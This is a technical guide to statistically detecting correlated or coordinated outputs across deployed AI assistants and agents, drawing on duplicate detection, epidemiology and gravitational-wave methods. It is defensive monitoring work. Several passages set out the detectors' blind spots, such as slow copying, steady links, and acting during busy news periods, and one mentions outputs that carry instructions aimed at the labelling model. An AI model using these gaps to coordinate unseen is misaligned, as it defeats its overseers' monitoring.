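*SimHash* compresses a text further, usually to 64 bits. The program lists the text's words or phrases, gives each a weight, and hashes each to 64 bits. It keeps 64 running totals, one for each bit position, starting at zero. For each word or phrase, it adds the weight to a total if the hash has a 1 in that position and subtracts the weight if it has a 0. A bit in the fingerprint is 1 if its total is positive. Changing a few words shifts each total only slightly, so most of the bits stay the same.

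Manku and colleagues tested SimHash on 8 billion web pages and counted two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most three bits. In a manual check, about a quarter of the pairs this rule reported were not near-duplicates, and the rule missed about a quarter of the pairs that were. Their sample contained equal numbers of pairs at each distance from one to ten bits, so the error rates in ordinary traffic could be quite different. Error rates are probably higher for short chatbot replies, because each word has a larger effect on a short reply's fingerprint.

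Some of the repeated fingerprints came from empty pages, "File not Found" messages and login pages. Language models also produce boilerplate, such as refusals and medical disclaimers. A detector should remove these passages before it calculates fingerprints, or it will keep matching outputs that share only a standard refusal.

### Embeddings and labels

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b, the *cosine similarity* is

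$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The rule counts two outputs as a match if this value exceeds a threshold.

The right threshold depends on the embedding model. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Incremental Clustering Baseline for Event Detection on Twitter*, used 0.5 for English tweets after trying several values, while *Artificial Hivemind* used 0.8 for model answers. Even at 0.8, at least a fifth of the pairs of answers that expressed different ideas to the same request would have counted as matches. Using the threshold to find candidates and another rule to decide matches is therefore safer.

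News monitoring has a similar problem, because two articles can read alike but cover different elections. In *Real-time News Story Identification*, Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues (2025) group incoming articles by the specific events, places and people they cover, which general text similarity doesn't capture. For the travel assistants, the equivalent is to extract the town's name from each output and require the names to be the same.

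A language model can also label each output. Schaeffer and colleagues used one to label the metaphors about time. This method handles paraphrase well, and the labels are trivial to compare, but it takes a model call for every output. Those calls add delay and usually make it the most expensive of the five methods.

If the labeller can make up its own labels, it may label one reply "harbour town" and an equivalent one "seaside resort", and the detector will miss the match. A fixed list of labels prevents this, but unusual answers then end up under "other", and two outputs with that label should not count as a match. The labeller can also give the same text different labels on different runs, for the same reasons that the Feynman answers varied. An output might also contain instructions telling the labeller which label to choose. An operator should compare a sample of labels with human judgements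 and repeat the check whenever the labelling model changes.

### Actions

Agents also fetch web pages, install software packages and place orders. These actions are easier to match than prose because they have a structured form. The detector first standardises each action, for example by removing tracking codes from a web address, and then comparing exact hashes is usually enough. Two agents that install the same version of the same package match, even if they explain the decision differently.

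Actions often matter most. *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece on testing military systems, argues that different wording rarely matters, but a different choice of tool may. It recommends checking whether systems keep to the same limits on their actions rather than whether their sentences are identical.

The operator still has to choose how much detail to compare. Two orders for the same stock at $20.01 and $20.02 differ under a rule that requires identical prices, but match under one that rounds to the nearest ten cents. One decision can also produce many actions. Installing one package may automatically install thirty others, and a detector that counts all 31 would treat a single shared choice as 31 matches. The detector should count only the package that the agent asked for.

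### Common and rare answers

Once every output has a category, the match probability is easy to calculate. If two unconnected deployments both give answer x with frequency $p_x$, the earlier formula reduces to the sum of the squared frequencies:

$$\sum_x p_x^2.$$

Suppose that each travel assistant names the same town in 30% of its answers and each of 700 other towns in 0.1%. The match probability is 0.3² + 700 × 0.001² = 0.0907, or about 9%. The most common town accounts for 99% of those matches. Two assistants agree on one of the other 700 towns in only about one of every 1,400 pairs of answers.

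The match probability depends heavily on the match rule. For the Feynman texts, it was between about 2% and 7% with exact hashing, but it is 0.992² + 0.008², or 98.4%, if the rule compares the wording of the birthplace. An operator who changes the rule has to measure the probability again.

Agreement on a rare answer is also stronger evidence of a link. If two deployments answer independently, both give answer x with probability $p_x^2$. If one copies the other, or both take their answer from the same source, the probability is $p_x$, assuming that the source favours the same answers as the deployments do. The observation is therefore $1/p_x$ times as likely if there is a link. That ratio is 3.3 for the favourite town and 1,000 for one of the others. Because ratios from separate matches multiply, it is convenient to add their logarithms, which gives each match a *rarity weight* of

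$$w_x=-\log_{10} p_x.$$

The favourite town has a weight of 0.52 and each of the others has a weight of 3. The score for a cluster of k deployments with one source is the weight multiplied by k − 1. Four assistants that name the same rare town therefore score 9, while four that name the favourite score about 1.6. Search engines use a similar weight for words, called inverse document frequency, so that a shared "the" counts for less than a shared "harbourmaster".

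These scores exaggerate the evidence if linked deployments only copy occasionally. When one deployment copies another in a share $c$ of its answers, agreement on answer $x$ is $1-c+c/p_x$ times as likely as it would be without a link. With $c$ = 1%, this ratio is only 11 for the rare town and 1.02 for the favourite. The rare match is still much stronger evidence, but the detector should compare its total score with the scores of unconnected deployments instead of treating it as odds.

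The frequencies of rare answers are also the hardest to measure. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples could have a frequency of 0.3%, so its weight should not exceed about 2.5. Frequencies can change quickly too. In the earlier example of the television programme, the share of answers that name the small town rises from one in 1,000 to a half, and the weight of a match on it falls from 3 to 0.3. A detector that still uses the old frequency will count matches caused by the programme as strong evidence of a link.

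### Keeping up with a live stream

A live detector has to compare each output with recent ones as it arrives. Researchers working on *first-story detection*, the search for breaking news in streams of text, solved much of this problem. Their programs compare each new document with earlier ones and report a new story if even the nearest is too different. A detector of correlated outputs runs the same search but reports a match when the nearest output is close enough.

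In 2010 Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko adapted first-story detection to Twitter, where comparing each tweet with all earlier ones would have taken too long. They used locality-sensitive hashing for cosine similarity. The program picks a random direction and records one bit for each text, depending on which side of that direction the text's list of numbers falls. Texts that point in similar directions usually get the same bit. If the program groups ten such bits into a key and keeps 30 tables with different keys, two texts with a similarity of 0.8 share at least one key 96% of the time, and two with a similarity of 0.15 do so 7% of the time. But two texts with a similarity of 0.7, typical of different ideas in answer to the same request, share a key 81% of the time. The lookup therefore excludes most unrelated texts, but the program still has to apply the match rule to the candidates that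 remain.

Early systems of this kind compared the words in tweets, but people often describe the same event in different words. *Enhancing First Story Detection Using Word Embeddings* (Moran, McCreadie and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by adding representations of word meaning to the hashing method. Ray and colleagues embed whole tweets, compare each new tweet with those in a sliding window, and add it to its nearest neighbour's group if the two are close enough. On 68,841 English tweets, their groups matched the human-labelled events better than those of a more complex method. Making the embeddings took 65 seconds on a graphics processor and grouping the tweets took 72 seconds on a notebook computer, while the more complex method took over five days. However, all the tweets were about known events, and most of a detector's traffic will not belong to any group.

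Their program compared each tweet with all of the previous 2,368, without first narrowing down the candidates, at a rate of about 2.3 million comparisons per second. At that speed, a detector with a ten-second window could compare every pair at up to about 475 outputs per second. For a given window, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the output rate, so ten times as many outputs would need a hundred times as many comparisons. A longer window also lowers the limit, to about 25 outputs per second for a one-hour window.

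For heavier traffic, SimHash fingerprints allow fast lookup without missing any pair within the permitted distance. Manku and colleagues divide the 64 bits into four blocks of 16. If two fingerprints differ in at most three bits, at least one block must be identical, so the detector needs only four tables, one for each block. With a million recent outputs and evenly spread fingerprints, each table returns about 16 candidates, so the detector checks about 64 fingerprints instead of a million.

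Systems that search embeddings often use a graph that links each item to its near neighbours, and search by following links towards the new item. Adding items to the graph takes much of the time. In *Slipstream*, Yang and Zhao (2026) add items faster by starting each search where the previous one ended. They report up to 30.8 times the throughput of other methods while finding at least 95% of the ten nearest neighbours. They tested it on video, where consecutive frames look alike. Consecutive outputs from unrelated deployments usually have little in common, so a detector would probably gain less.

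The detector also has to remove outputs from the index once they are older than the window. Removing an item from a graph can break the paths that searches depend on. In *ANNLib* (2026), searches skip items marked as deleted, and a later cleanup removes them in batches and repairs the links. With hash tables, the detector can start a new table every few seconds and discard the oldest one whole.

For exact hashes of actions, an even smaller structure, the *Bloom filter*, can be used to check whether the same action occurred recently. It is an array of bits that sometimes reports a match for an item it has never stored but never misses one it has. *Guarded Epoch Bloom Filters for Sliding-Window Membership* (2026) adds expiry and guarantees no misses among the last W items. Because W is a number of items, the filter covers less time when traffic is heavy, so an operator who wants a ten-second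 window has to set W for the busiest ten seconds. The filter doesn't record who performed the action or when, so the detector must look this up before counting a coincidence.

*Sublinear Sketches for Approximate Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Density Estimation* (2025) describes a data structure that estimates how many items in the current window share a hash slot with a new one. A detector could use it to update rarity weights as a news story spreads. The structure counts items, not deployments, so the detector must also keep a separate list of the deployments behind each answer to find clusters.

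## Counting coincidences and finding clusters in time

After identifying matching outputs, detecting correlation requires determining which matches are close enough in time to matter and how many of those to expect by chance. The simplest method counts pairs of matching outputs.

### Expected coincidences between two streams

Take two unconnected deployments that produce outputs at random moments, at average rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, and watch them for a time T. The first produces about $r_1T$ outputs. An output of the second coincides with one of these only if it comes at most W before or after it, so it has to fall in an interval of length 2W. On average the second deployment produces $r_2 \times 2W$ outputs in such an interval, and each of them matches with the match probability m. The expected number of coincidences is therefore

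$$E = r_1\,r_2\,T \times 2W \times m.$$

Suppose 40 deployments each produce one output a minute, W is 10 seconds and m is 0.001. Over one hour, a single pair should have 60 × 60 × 1 × (20/3600) × 0.001 = 0.02 coincidences. Forty deployments form 780 pairs, so the expected total is 15.6 coincidences an hour even if no deployments are linked.

The total can hide a linked pair. If two deployments match three times in an hour, the total rises from about 16 to about 19. This is well within ordinary variation, because a *Poisson* count (the number of rare events that occur independently) with a mean of 15.6 has a standard deviation of about 4. But three coincidences are 150 times the expected number for that pair, and some pair among the 780 would reach three by chance only about once in 41 days. A detector should therefore count coincidences for each pair as well as in total.

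The formula also assumes that the two rates do not rise and fall together. If all 40 deployments worked only during the same twelve hours each day but twice as fast, they would produce as many outputs as before but twice as many coincidences.

### Choosing the window

A longer window lets in more chance matches. Suppose two linked deployments share one answer an hour, five seconds apart. With a short window W that gives an expected 0.02 chance matches, that coincidence stands out. With W set to half an hour, the expected number is 3.6, and one more would go unnoticed. But a window shorter than the usual delay between linked outputs misses them.

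No single window length suited all 14 of the labelled social media influence campaigns examined in *Setting the clock*. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested windows from ten seconds to one day. They linked accounts that reposted the same post within the same window, then looked for tightly linked groups. When a short window contained a group made up mainly of campaign accounts, the group usually included few other accounts. Longer windows mixed in more ordinary users who had reposted the same popular posts. However, short windows almost never revealed two of the campaigns, one in the Armenian data and one in the Venezuelan, while two others showed up in more than 80% of even the shortest windows.

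Cutting time into adjacent slots can also separate outputs that occur close together. With ten-second slots, two outputs five seconds apart land in different slots half the time. Measuring the gap between outputs directly, as the formula does, avoids this, and so do overlapping windows. Panayiotou and colleagues found that overlap made little difference to their results, but their procedure already repairs some of the splits by merging each window with the next before looking for groups.

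### The Knox and Mantel tests

Counting pairs that are close in two respects at once comes from epidemiology. In the 1960s, E. G. Knox counted pairs of cases that were close in both space and time to look for signs that a disease was spreading. *Exploratory space-time analysis of dengue incidence in Trinidad* explains that the expected number of such pairs comes from multiplying the row and column totals of a two-by-two table, which assumes that closeness in space is unrelated to closeness in time.

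For model outputs, a match between two outputs takes the place of closeness in space. This table shows what to expect from one hour of the 40 deployments, counting only pairs of outputs from different deployments and ignoring the small effect of the start and end of the hour.

| | Within 10 seconds | Further apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 15.6 | 2,792.4 | 2,808 |
| Do not match | 15,584.4 | 2,789,607.6 | 2,805,192 |
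| Total | 15,600 | 2,792,400 | 2,808,000 |

The expected count in the top left cell is 2,808 × 15,600 / 2,808,000, the same 15.6 as before. The coincidence formula needs a match probability measured beforehand, while the Knox test calculates it from the same hour's data (2,808 matching pairs out of 2,808,000). If shared training makes all the models match five times as often, the expected count rises along with the observed one, and the test does not flag the increase. The test only measures whether matching outputs are closer in time than other outputs are. A link that produces matches at all delays up to an hour would raise the totals too, so the test would not detect it.

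The usual significance test for such a table gives wrong p-values here, because each output belongs to 2,340 pairs and the pairs are not independent. Nathan Mantel's solution, published in 1967, was to shuffle the times among the cases many times and see how often the shuffled data contain as many close pairs as the real data. He also replaced the two yes-or-no questions with degrees of closeness. For outputs, this means adding up

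$$\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,g_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is how similar outputs i and j are and $g_{ij}$ is a weight that falls as the time between them grows. This removes the sharp limits, but someone still has to decide how quickly the weight falls.

The choice of distance and time limits is a persistent weakness of the Knox test. The Trinidad study called two cases close if they were nearer than the average pair. *Spatial and space–time clustering of childhood acute leukaemia in France* tried seven distances and five lengths of time, with 499 shuffles of the dates. One or two of those 35 combinations should pass a 5% test by chance. *Space-time clustering of childhood central nervous system tumours in Yorkshire, UK* calls the choice of limits "entirely arbitrary" and warns that trying several leads to multiple testing. *Two-stage algorithms for visually exploring spatio-temporal clustering of avian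 influenza virus outbreaks* searches for the limits that give the strongest association, but treats the result as exploratory because no rigorous test has been developed for limits chosen this way.

### Clusters of several deployments

Counting pairs does little to distinguish ten deployments that give the same answer together from scattered pairs. A cluster count is a direct search for groups of at least k deployments. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) apply this kind of rule in *MoltGraph* to agents that act on the same post within a set number of minutes.

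In the 40-deployment example, the other 39 deployments produce about 13 outputs within ten seconds either side of any given output, so each output has on average 13 × 0.001 = 0.013 matching neighbours. A cluster of four needs three of them. Under a Poisson approximation this has a probability of about 0.013³/6, or 3.7 in ten million. With 2,400 outputs an hour, it happens about once in 48 days. For N deployments that each produce outputs at rate r, the general formula is

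$$\text{clusters per unit of time} \approx N r\,\frac{\mu^{\,k-1}}{(k-1)!}, \qquad \mu = (N-1)\,r \times 2W \times m.$$

Ten seconds on either side makes a 20-second window, which gives the same rate as a 20-second window starting with the cluster's first output. If all four outputs must fall within ten seconds, clusters of four appear only about once in 380 days. Halving the window halves the number of pair coincidences but divides the number of clusters of four by eight, so the choice of window matters even more when counting clusters than when counting pairs.

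These figures apply when all answers are equally popular. A shared favourite makes clusters much more common, as the earlier example of 100 towns showed. Suppose every deployment gives the same favourite answer 3.2% of the time, and its other answers almost never match another deployment's. The match probability is still about 0.001, and the detector still finds 15.6 pair coincidences an hour on average. But an output that gives the favourite answer has an average of 13 × 0.032, or about 0.41, matching neighbours. Outputs with at least three matching neighbours therefore occur about every hour and a half instead of every 48 days.

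Clusters also inflate the hourly pair count. Ten deployments that give the same answer within ten seconds add 45 pairs, nearly three times the usual hourly total. Someone who sees only the hourly count can't tell whether one group acted together or 45 separate pairs happened to match. Smaller clusters that arise by chance also make the count more variable. With the favourite answer, the count's standard deviation is about 5.3 instead of 4, so a threshold based on the Poisson distribution would produce more false alarms than intended.

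### Scanning windows of several lengths

A burst of matching outputs may last ten seconds or ten minutes, and its length usually isn't known beforehand, so a detector can use a *scan statistic*. It slides windows of several lengths along the record, scores each by how far its count exceeds the expected count, and takes the highest score. Joseph Naus studied the method in the 1960s, and health departments now use a version by the statistician Martin Kulldorff to look for outbreaks.

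Kulldorff's score is a *likelihood ratio*. It compares how well two explanations fit the data, one in which the rate is higher inside the window than outside and one in which it is the same everywhere. If a window contains c of the C events on record, and μ of them would be expected there under the null model, the ratio is

$$\text{LR} = \left(\frac{c}{\mu}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{C-c}{C-\mu}\right)^{C-c}$$

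when c is greater than μ. Windows with fewer events than expected do not count. Suppose the 40 deployments are travel assistants that named one town 60 times in the past hour, which is 2.5% of their 2,400 answers. At a steady rate, they would have named it once a minute.

| Window ending now | Times named | Expected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 0.17 | 370 |
| 1 minute | 7 | 1 | 2,800 |
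| 5 minutes | 13 | 5 | 150 |

The one-minute window has the highest ratio, although the shortest window has the largest relative excess and the longest has the most events. As with clusters, each deployment should count only once per window.

All three windows end at the present, as they do in Kulldorff's *prospective* version, which looks only for bursts still under way. This leaves far fewer windows to check. If the detector moves in ten-second steps and considers lengths of up to five minutes, an hour contains over 10,000 windows, but only 30 of them end now. The detector has to run often, however, because a ten-second burst that ended 50 seconds ago appears only in windows of at least a minute, mixed with everything that has happened since.

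Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, ran a prospective scan on emergency department visits in New York City, using circles with a radius of up to five kilometres and periods of one to seven days. The expected number of cases for an area on a given day was the area's share of all cases multiplied by the city's total for that day, so a citywide increase did not by itself raise the score. The strongest signal by patients' home addresses was 63 diarrhoea cases in two days, against an expected 34.7, just before a sharp citywide rise.

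The same calculation adjusts for busy periods if each town that the assistants name is treated as an area. If the assistants had given twice as many answers as usual in the last minute, the expected number for the town would have been 2 instead of 1, and the ratio would have fallen from 2,800 to about 54. The New York team also learned that gaps in the data can look like outbreaks, when missing hospital records produced several highly significant signals in its first trials. Late or incomplete logs from a provider could cause similar false signals in a detector.

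Estimating the expected count from the same hour has a drawback when a burst is long. Suppose the assistants usually name the town 30 times in half an hour, and for the last half hour they have named it 60 times. The hour's total is now 90, so a steady rate would put 45 in each half, and the ratio is only about 160. A longer history would give the correct expectation of 30, and the detector could then use a simpler score that looks only inside the window,

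$$\left(\frac{c}{\mu}\right)^{c} e^{\,\mu-c},$$

which comes to about 108,000. *Semantic Scan* (2016), which searches streams of text for local events, compares counts with baselines in a similar way.

### Why the maximum needs its own null distribution

A ratio of 2,800 does not mean that the odds of a real burst are 2,800 to 1, because the formula fits the increased rate to the same data and the detector reports the best of many windows. With 1,000 possible answers and 30 lengths, the detector examines 30,000 windows in each scan. If each window had a one-in-1,000 chance of passing its test when there was no burst, about 30 would pass every ten seconds on average.

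Dividing the significance level by 30,000 would make the detector needlessly insensitive, because many of the windows overlap and contain nearly the same events. Kulldorff instead repeats the whole search on data simulated under the null model and records the highest ratio from each run. If three of 999 simulated maxima exceed the real one, the real one ranks fourth out of 1,000, and the p-value is 0.004. Every simulated record goes through the same search, so the p-value already accounts for the number of windows and their overlap. The same approach would work for a Knox test whose limits are chosen by a search.

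The simulations require a lot of computation for a live detector. With 999 of them, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.001. That was enough in New York, where a result this extreme would occur by chance about once in 2.7 years of daily analyses. A detector that scans every ten seconds would produce one by chance about every 2.8 hours. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) describes two ways to reduce the computation. The first fits a smooth curve, the Gumbel distribution, to a small number of simulated maxima and uses the curve to estimate the rarer values. In one set of tests, this was sometimes as sensitive with a tenth of the simulations. The second compares the current maximum with earlier ones from periods when nothing was wrong. When a researcher compared these approaches on three medical data sets, the p-values from simulation and from the Gumbel curve were both misleading and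 caused too many false alarms. Using past maxima requires no null model, but it assumes that nothing was wrong in the earlier periods.

### Measuring gaps instead of setting a window

A fixed window records only whether a gap is shorter than the limit. With a limit of three minutes, gaps of five seconds and 170 seconds count the same. Iannucci and colleagues avoid the limit by measuring the gaps themselves. For two accounts that acted on the same item, such as a post or a hashtag, they measure the time from each action by one account to the other account's next action on that item. They do this in both directions and average the gaps.

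To find out whether the average is unusually short, they compare it with 100 replicates in which the accounts act on the item at random times under a null model. If r of the replicates have an average gap at least as short, the p-value for the item is (r + 1)/101. They then combine the p-values of all the items that the pair shares, using a method that Ronald Fisher devised for independent tests. Fisher's statistic for n items is

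$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i,$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom if the null model is true. For three items with p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.10, X is 17.0 and the combined p-value is about 0.009, which is stronger evidence than any of the three alone.

For model outputs, each answer counts as an item. Two assistants that named a dozen of the same towns would have a dozen p-values, one per town, and these p-values could have quite different timescales.

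Evidence that the statistic works comes from social media. Iannucci and colleagues turned the p-values into scores and used them to look for the accounts behind 26 labelled influence operations. They measured success with F1, which is 1 when a method finds every labelled account and no others. Their best median F1 using reposts was 0.62, compared with 0.34 for an earlier method that also used reposts and 0.39 for the best earlier method overall. The comparison is imperfect because their method was given the number of accounts to look for and the earlier evaluation used the labels differently.

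The statistic measures timing only for items that both accounts acted on. It doesn't measure how unlikely the shared choices are, so it would not flag two assistants that recommend the same ten obscure towns on different days. A single shared item can't give a p-value below 1/101, so one joint action is never convincing by itself. Fisher's method can also weaken the evidence for a link. If two assistants share three answers, each with the smallest possible p-value, the combined p-value is about 0.0001. Adding 27 shared answers with ordinary timing raises it to about 0.03.

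Averaging the gaps in both directions weakens the test when one deployment follows another. Suppose assistant A names a town at 10:00:00 and 10:30:00, and B names it 6 seconds after the first and 8 seconds after the second. The average also includes the gap of nearly half an hour between B's first answer and A's second, which raises it to about ten minutes. If each assistant named the town at two random moments in an hour, the average would be at least this short about a quarter of the time. The gaps from A to B alone average 7 seconds, which would happen by chance well under 1% of the time.

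### Delayed replies and lead–lag plots

Each of these statistics is blind to some kinds of link, and a detector that calculates several of them will miss fewer.

| Statistic | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidences per pair | Two deployments that agree repeatedly | Replies slower than W, and a large group that acts together only once |
| Cluster count | Many deployments that act at once | Two deployments that keep matching each other |
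| Scan statistic | Bursts of unknown length | A steady link, which raises the rate inside and outside the window alike |
| Knox test | Matches that are closer in time than other outputs | Replies slower than the limit |
| Mean gap | Repeated closeness when the timescale is unknown | A single joint action, and one-way replies among many repeats |

*Epidemiology of childhood leukaemia in Greater London* extends Knox's method to allow for a long delay between contracting a disease and falling ill. Comparing the dates when symptoms began assumes that this delay is short, which the paper describes as unlikely for leukaemia.

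Another solution, the *incremental Knox test*, sorts the close pairs by the length of the gap. *Spatiotemporal analysis and the characteristics of the case transmission network*, on COVID-19 in Zhejiang, China, uses this test to find the disease's serial interval, the usual time between one case and a case it causes.

A *lead–lag plot* shows the time gaps between matching outputs from two streams, A and B, and which output came first. For every pair of matching outputs, the detector subtracts the time of A's output from the time of B's and adds one to the bar for that difference. Neuroscientists use the same kind of plot, called a cross-correlogram, to see whether one nerve cell tends to fire after another. If A and B are unconnected and produce outputs at random times, all the bars have about the same expected height. The coincidence formula gives that height, with the bar's width in place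 of 2W.

The following table gives the expected heights of 20-second bars after one day for two deployments from the 40-deployment example. In each of the last three columns, the link affects 2% of a deployment's outputs, or about 29 a day.

| Time of B minus time of A | Unconnected | Both react to the same events | B copies A after about 40 seconds | Each copies the other after about 20 seconds |
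|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to −30 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −30 to −10 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 29 |
| −10 to +10 seconds | 0.5 | 29 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +10 to +30 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 29 |
| +30 to +50 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 29 | 0.5 |

A coincidence count with W set to 10 seconds covers only the middle row. It would detect the shared events but show nothing unusual for either kind of copying, even though B repeats A 29 times a day. Widening the window to 50 seconds would include the copies, but the total would still not show which model was copying the other.

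The plot can also combine many weak links. If all 39 other deployments copied A in only 0.1% of cases, each would add between one and two copies a day, too few to stand out in its own plot. Putting A's outputs at time zero and adding up the matches of the other 39 gives an expected height of about 75 in the bar for the usual delay and about 19 in each of the other bars. A detector that searches many delays and possible leaders for the tallest bar has the same problem as the scan statistic, so it has to compare that bar with the tallest bars in simulated data.

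A bar on B's side of zero shows that B tends to come later, but it doesn't prove that B reads A. Both may be reacting to the same news, with B running on slower servers, or B's clock may be 40 seconds fast. An investigator can check this by separately plotting the matches that clearly come from public events. If B lags by 40 seconds there too, the delay probably comes from B's servers or clock. If B lags by 40 seconds on everything except the news, copying becomes a much better explanation.

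## Setting the baseline for timing

Suppose users of all 40 deployments start asking about a breaking news story, which raises the match probability from 0.001 to 0.05. Pair coincidences rise in proportion, from 15.6 to 780 an hour, even though the deployments have no contact with each other. Clusters increase far more. An output now has 13 × 0.05 = 0.65 matching neighbours on average, and a 2.8% chance of having at least three. In a full day of such traffic, about 1,600 of the 57,600 outputs would be in an apparent cluster of four, compared with one about every 48 days before the story. If a single answer accounted for all the matches, each deployment would give it about 22% of the time, and about 7,200 outputs a day would be in such clusters.

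The baseline should rise when a news story increases traffic, unless the operator also wants alarms for joint failures. It should also allow for working hours, jobs that start on the hour, and the burst of delayed answers after an outage. Most methods build the baseline by altering the real logs and counting the coincidences again. They treat timing patterns that remain after the alteration as chance, and can raise an alarm for patterns that the alteration removes.

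### Shuffling

The crudest alteration moves every output to a random time. *Inferring information flow in spike-train data sets using a trial-shuffle method* describes this shuffle for recordings of nerve cells, along with a milder version that shuffles only the gaps between events. Neither preserves a deployment's busy hours, so deployments that are merely active at the same hours will look linked.

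A better method leaves the times alone and shuffles each deployment's answers among its own outputs, which amounts to Mantel's shuffle within each deployment. This preserves when each deployment is active and how often it gives each answer, but breaks the link between an answer and the time it appeared. If a news story prompts similar answers within an hour, the shuffle spreads them over the whole day, and the baseline is too low during that hour.

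An operator can also shuffle the deployments' names among the outputs of the same hour. The texts keep their original times, so the story and its clusters remain in the baseline. The shuffle removes only the information about which deployments match each other, so a single pair can still raise an alarm but the hourly total cannot. During the story each pair has one expected coincidence an hour instead of 0.02, and about 63 of the 780 pairs will have three or more by chance. Three coincidences in an hour would ordinarily point to a link, but during the story they are very weak evidence of one. This shuffle assumes that any deployment could have produced any of the outputs. Two deployments that run on the same model and favour the same town will match unusually often, so the operator should swap names only among deployments with similar models and users.

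A third option is to shuffle within a topic. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, did this with Supreme Court hearings and discussions between Wikipedia editors. Long remarks tended to get long replies, but perhaps only because some conversations had long remarks throughout. To test this, they shuffled one speaker's replies within each conversation, which kept the topic and the speaker's habits but separated each remark from its reply. The association fell significantly, so speakers were also responding to the length of the remark just before. Length also explained much of the apparent imitation of style. In one direction of the court data, the apparent agreement in the use of articles fell by a factor of about 4.8 after they accounted for length.

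For deployments, the equivalent is to shuffle answers only among outputs about the same story. The baseline then includes the story's effect, and the test checks whether matches within the story are closer in time than the baseline predicts. The result depends heavily on how a story is defined. If it is defined as "outputs that name this town", every output in the group matches every other, and the shuffle changes nothing.

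### Shifting whole streams

Gravitational-wave observatories avoid shuffling. LIGO has detectors in Washington State and Louisiana that register tiny distortions of space. A gravitational wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between them, so LIGO's main search for merging black holes counted events as coincident if they occurred within 15 milliseconds of each other, allowing 5 milliseconds for uncertainty in the arrival times. The researchers could not calculate how often noise alone would produce such coincidences, because the noise followed no simple distribution. They also could not measure the noise by itself, because the detectors cannot be shielded from gravitational waves.

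They added an offset to one detector's time stamps and counted coincidences again. Abbott (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, explains that the offset has to be long compared with the travel time, so that the two halves of a real wave no longer line up. The search used offsets in multiples of 0.1 seconds. With an observation time T and steps of length δ, there are about T/δ possible shifts, and each supplies another T of artificial data. The total background time is therefore

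$$T_b \approx \frac{T^2}{\delta}.$$

For 16 days and 0.1 seconds, this comes to about 606,000 years, close to the reported 608,000. No chance coincidence in that time was as strong as the real event of September 14, 2015. The search covered three classes of signal, so the researchers divided by three and reported a false alarm rate below one in 203,000 years.

To turn the background into a probability, Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *GW150914*, use

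$$1-\exp\left(-T\,\frac{1+n_b}{T_b}\right),$$

where n_b is the number of background events stronger than the real one. With n_b = 0, this gives 7 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ after the correction for three classes. The search's next-best candidate had a false alarm rate of one in 2.3 years. The chance of such an event in 16 days is about 2%, which the researchers considered too high to claim a detection with confidence.

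An operator with 30 days of logs from two deployments could shift one stream in steps of five minutes and get about 710 years of background. That figure is probably too high. The probability formula requires the shifts to give independent counts, which the LIGO team checked by comparing the counts from neighbouring shifts. Conversations often stay on one topic for more than five minutes, so neighbouring shifts of a deployment's output would count many of the same matches. All the shifts also rearrange the same events, and *On the background estimation by time slides in a network* (2009) shows that beyond some point, extra shifts no longer make the estimated false alarm rate more precise.

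The right offset is also harder to choose for deployments than for gravitational-wave detectors. *Upper limits from the LIGO and TAMA detectors* used offsets of 5 to 115 seconds. These were longer than a wave's travel time between detectors and any echo of noise within one detector, but shorter than the time over which the rate of noise events changed. The speed of light limits how late a gravitational wave can arrive, but no such limit applies to an agent, which can act on a message hours after reading it. Calling an offset "longer than any real link" therefore assumes something about the kind of link the operator hopes to find. Shifts of whole hours keep jobs that start on the hour aligned, and shifts of whole days keep working hours aligned, but 30 days of logs allow only 29 different daily shifts.

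### Why shifting leaves shared events in the alarm

Suppose the news story lasts one hour of an otherwise ordinary day. The 40 deployments will have about 23 × 15.6 + 780 = 1,139 coincidences. If the operator shifts the streams against each other by six hours, the story hour of one deployment lines up with an ordinary hour of another, so the match probability returns to 0.001 and the baseline is 374. The excess of 765 comes entirely from the story, and the detector raises an alarm about deployments that have never been in contact.

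LIGO once had the same problem with two detectors side by side at Hanford, in Washington State, because a local disturbance could shake both. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) points out that shifting their data in time against each other removes this shared noise from the background, which makes false coincidences seem rarer than they are. The search in *Search for gravitational waves from binary black hole inspiral, merger and ringdown* (2011) discarded every event that appeared in the two Hanford detectors but not in Louisiana. The LIGO and TAMA search shifted the data from both Hanford detectors by the same amount, so that any shared noise stayed in the background.

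An operator can copy that last approach by grouping deployments that read the same news feed and shifting each group in time as a block. Coincidences within a group remain in the baseline, so the detector can find links between groups but not within them. When a story reaches every deployment, they all belong to one group, and there is no other group to shift it against.

Separate measurements of the disturbance are more useful. Each LIGO site has seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors, and Abbott reports that any outside disturbance large enough to imitate the signal would have shown up clearly in them. The analysts also excluded periods when they knew something was disturbing a detector. An operator could similarly track news traffic and use a different baseline while a story is under way. Excluding those news periods would be risky because someone directing several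 deployments could wait for a busy news day to act.

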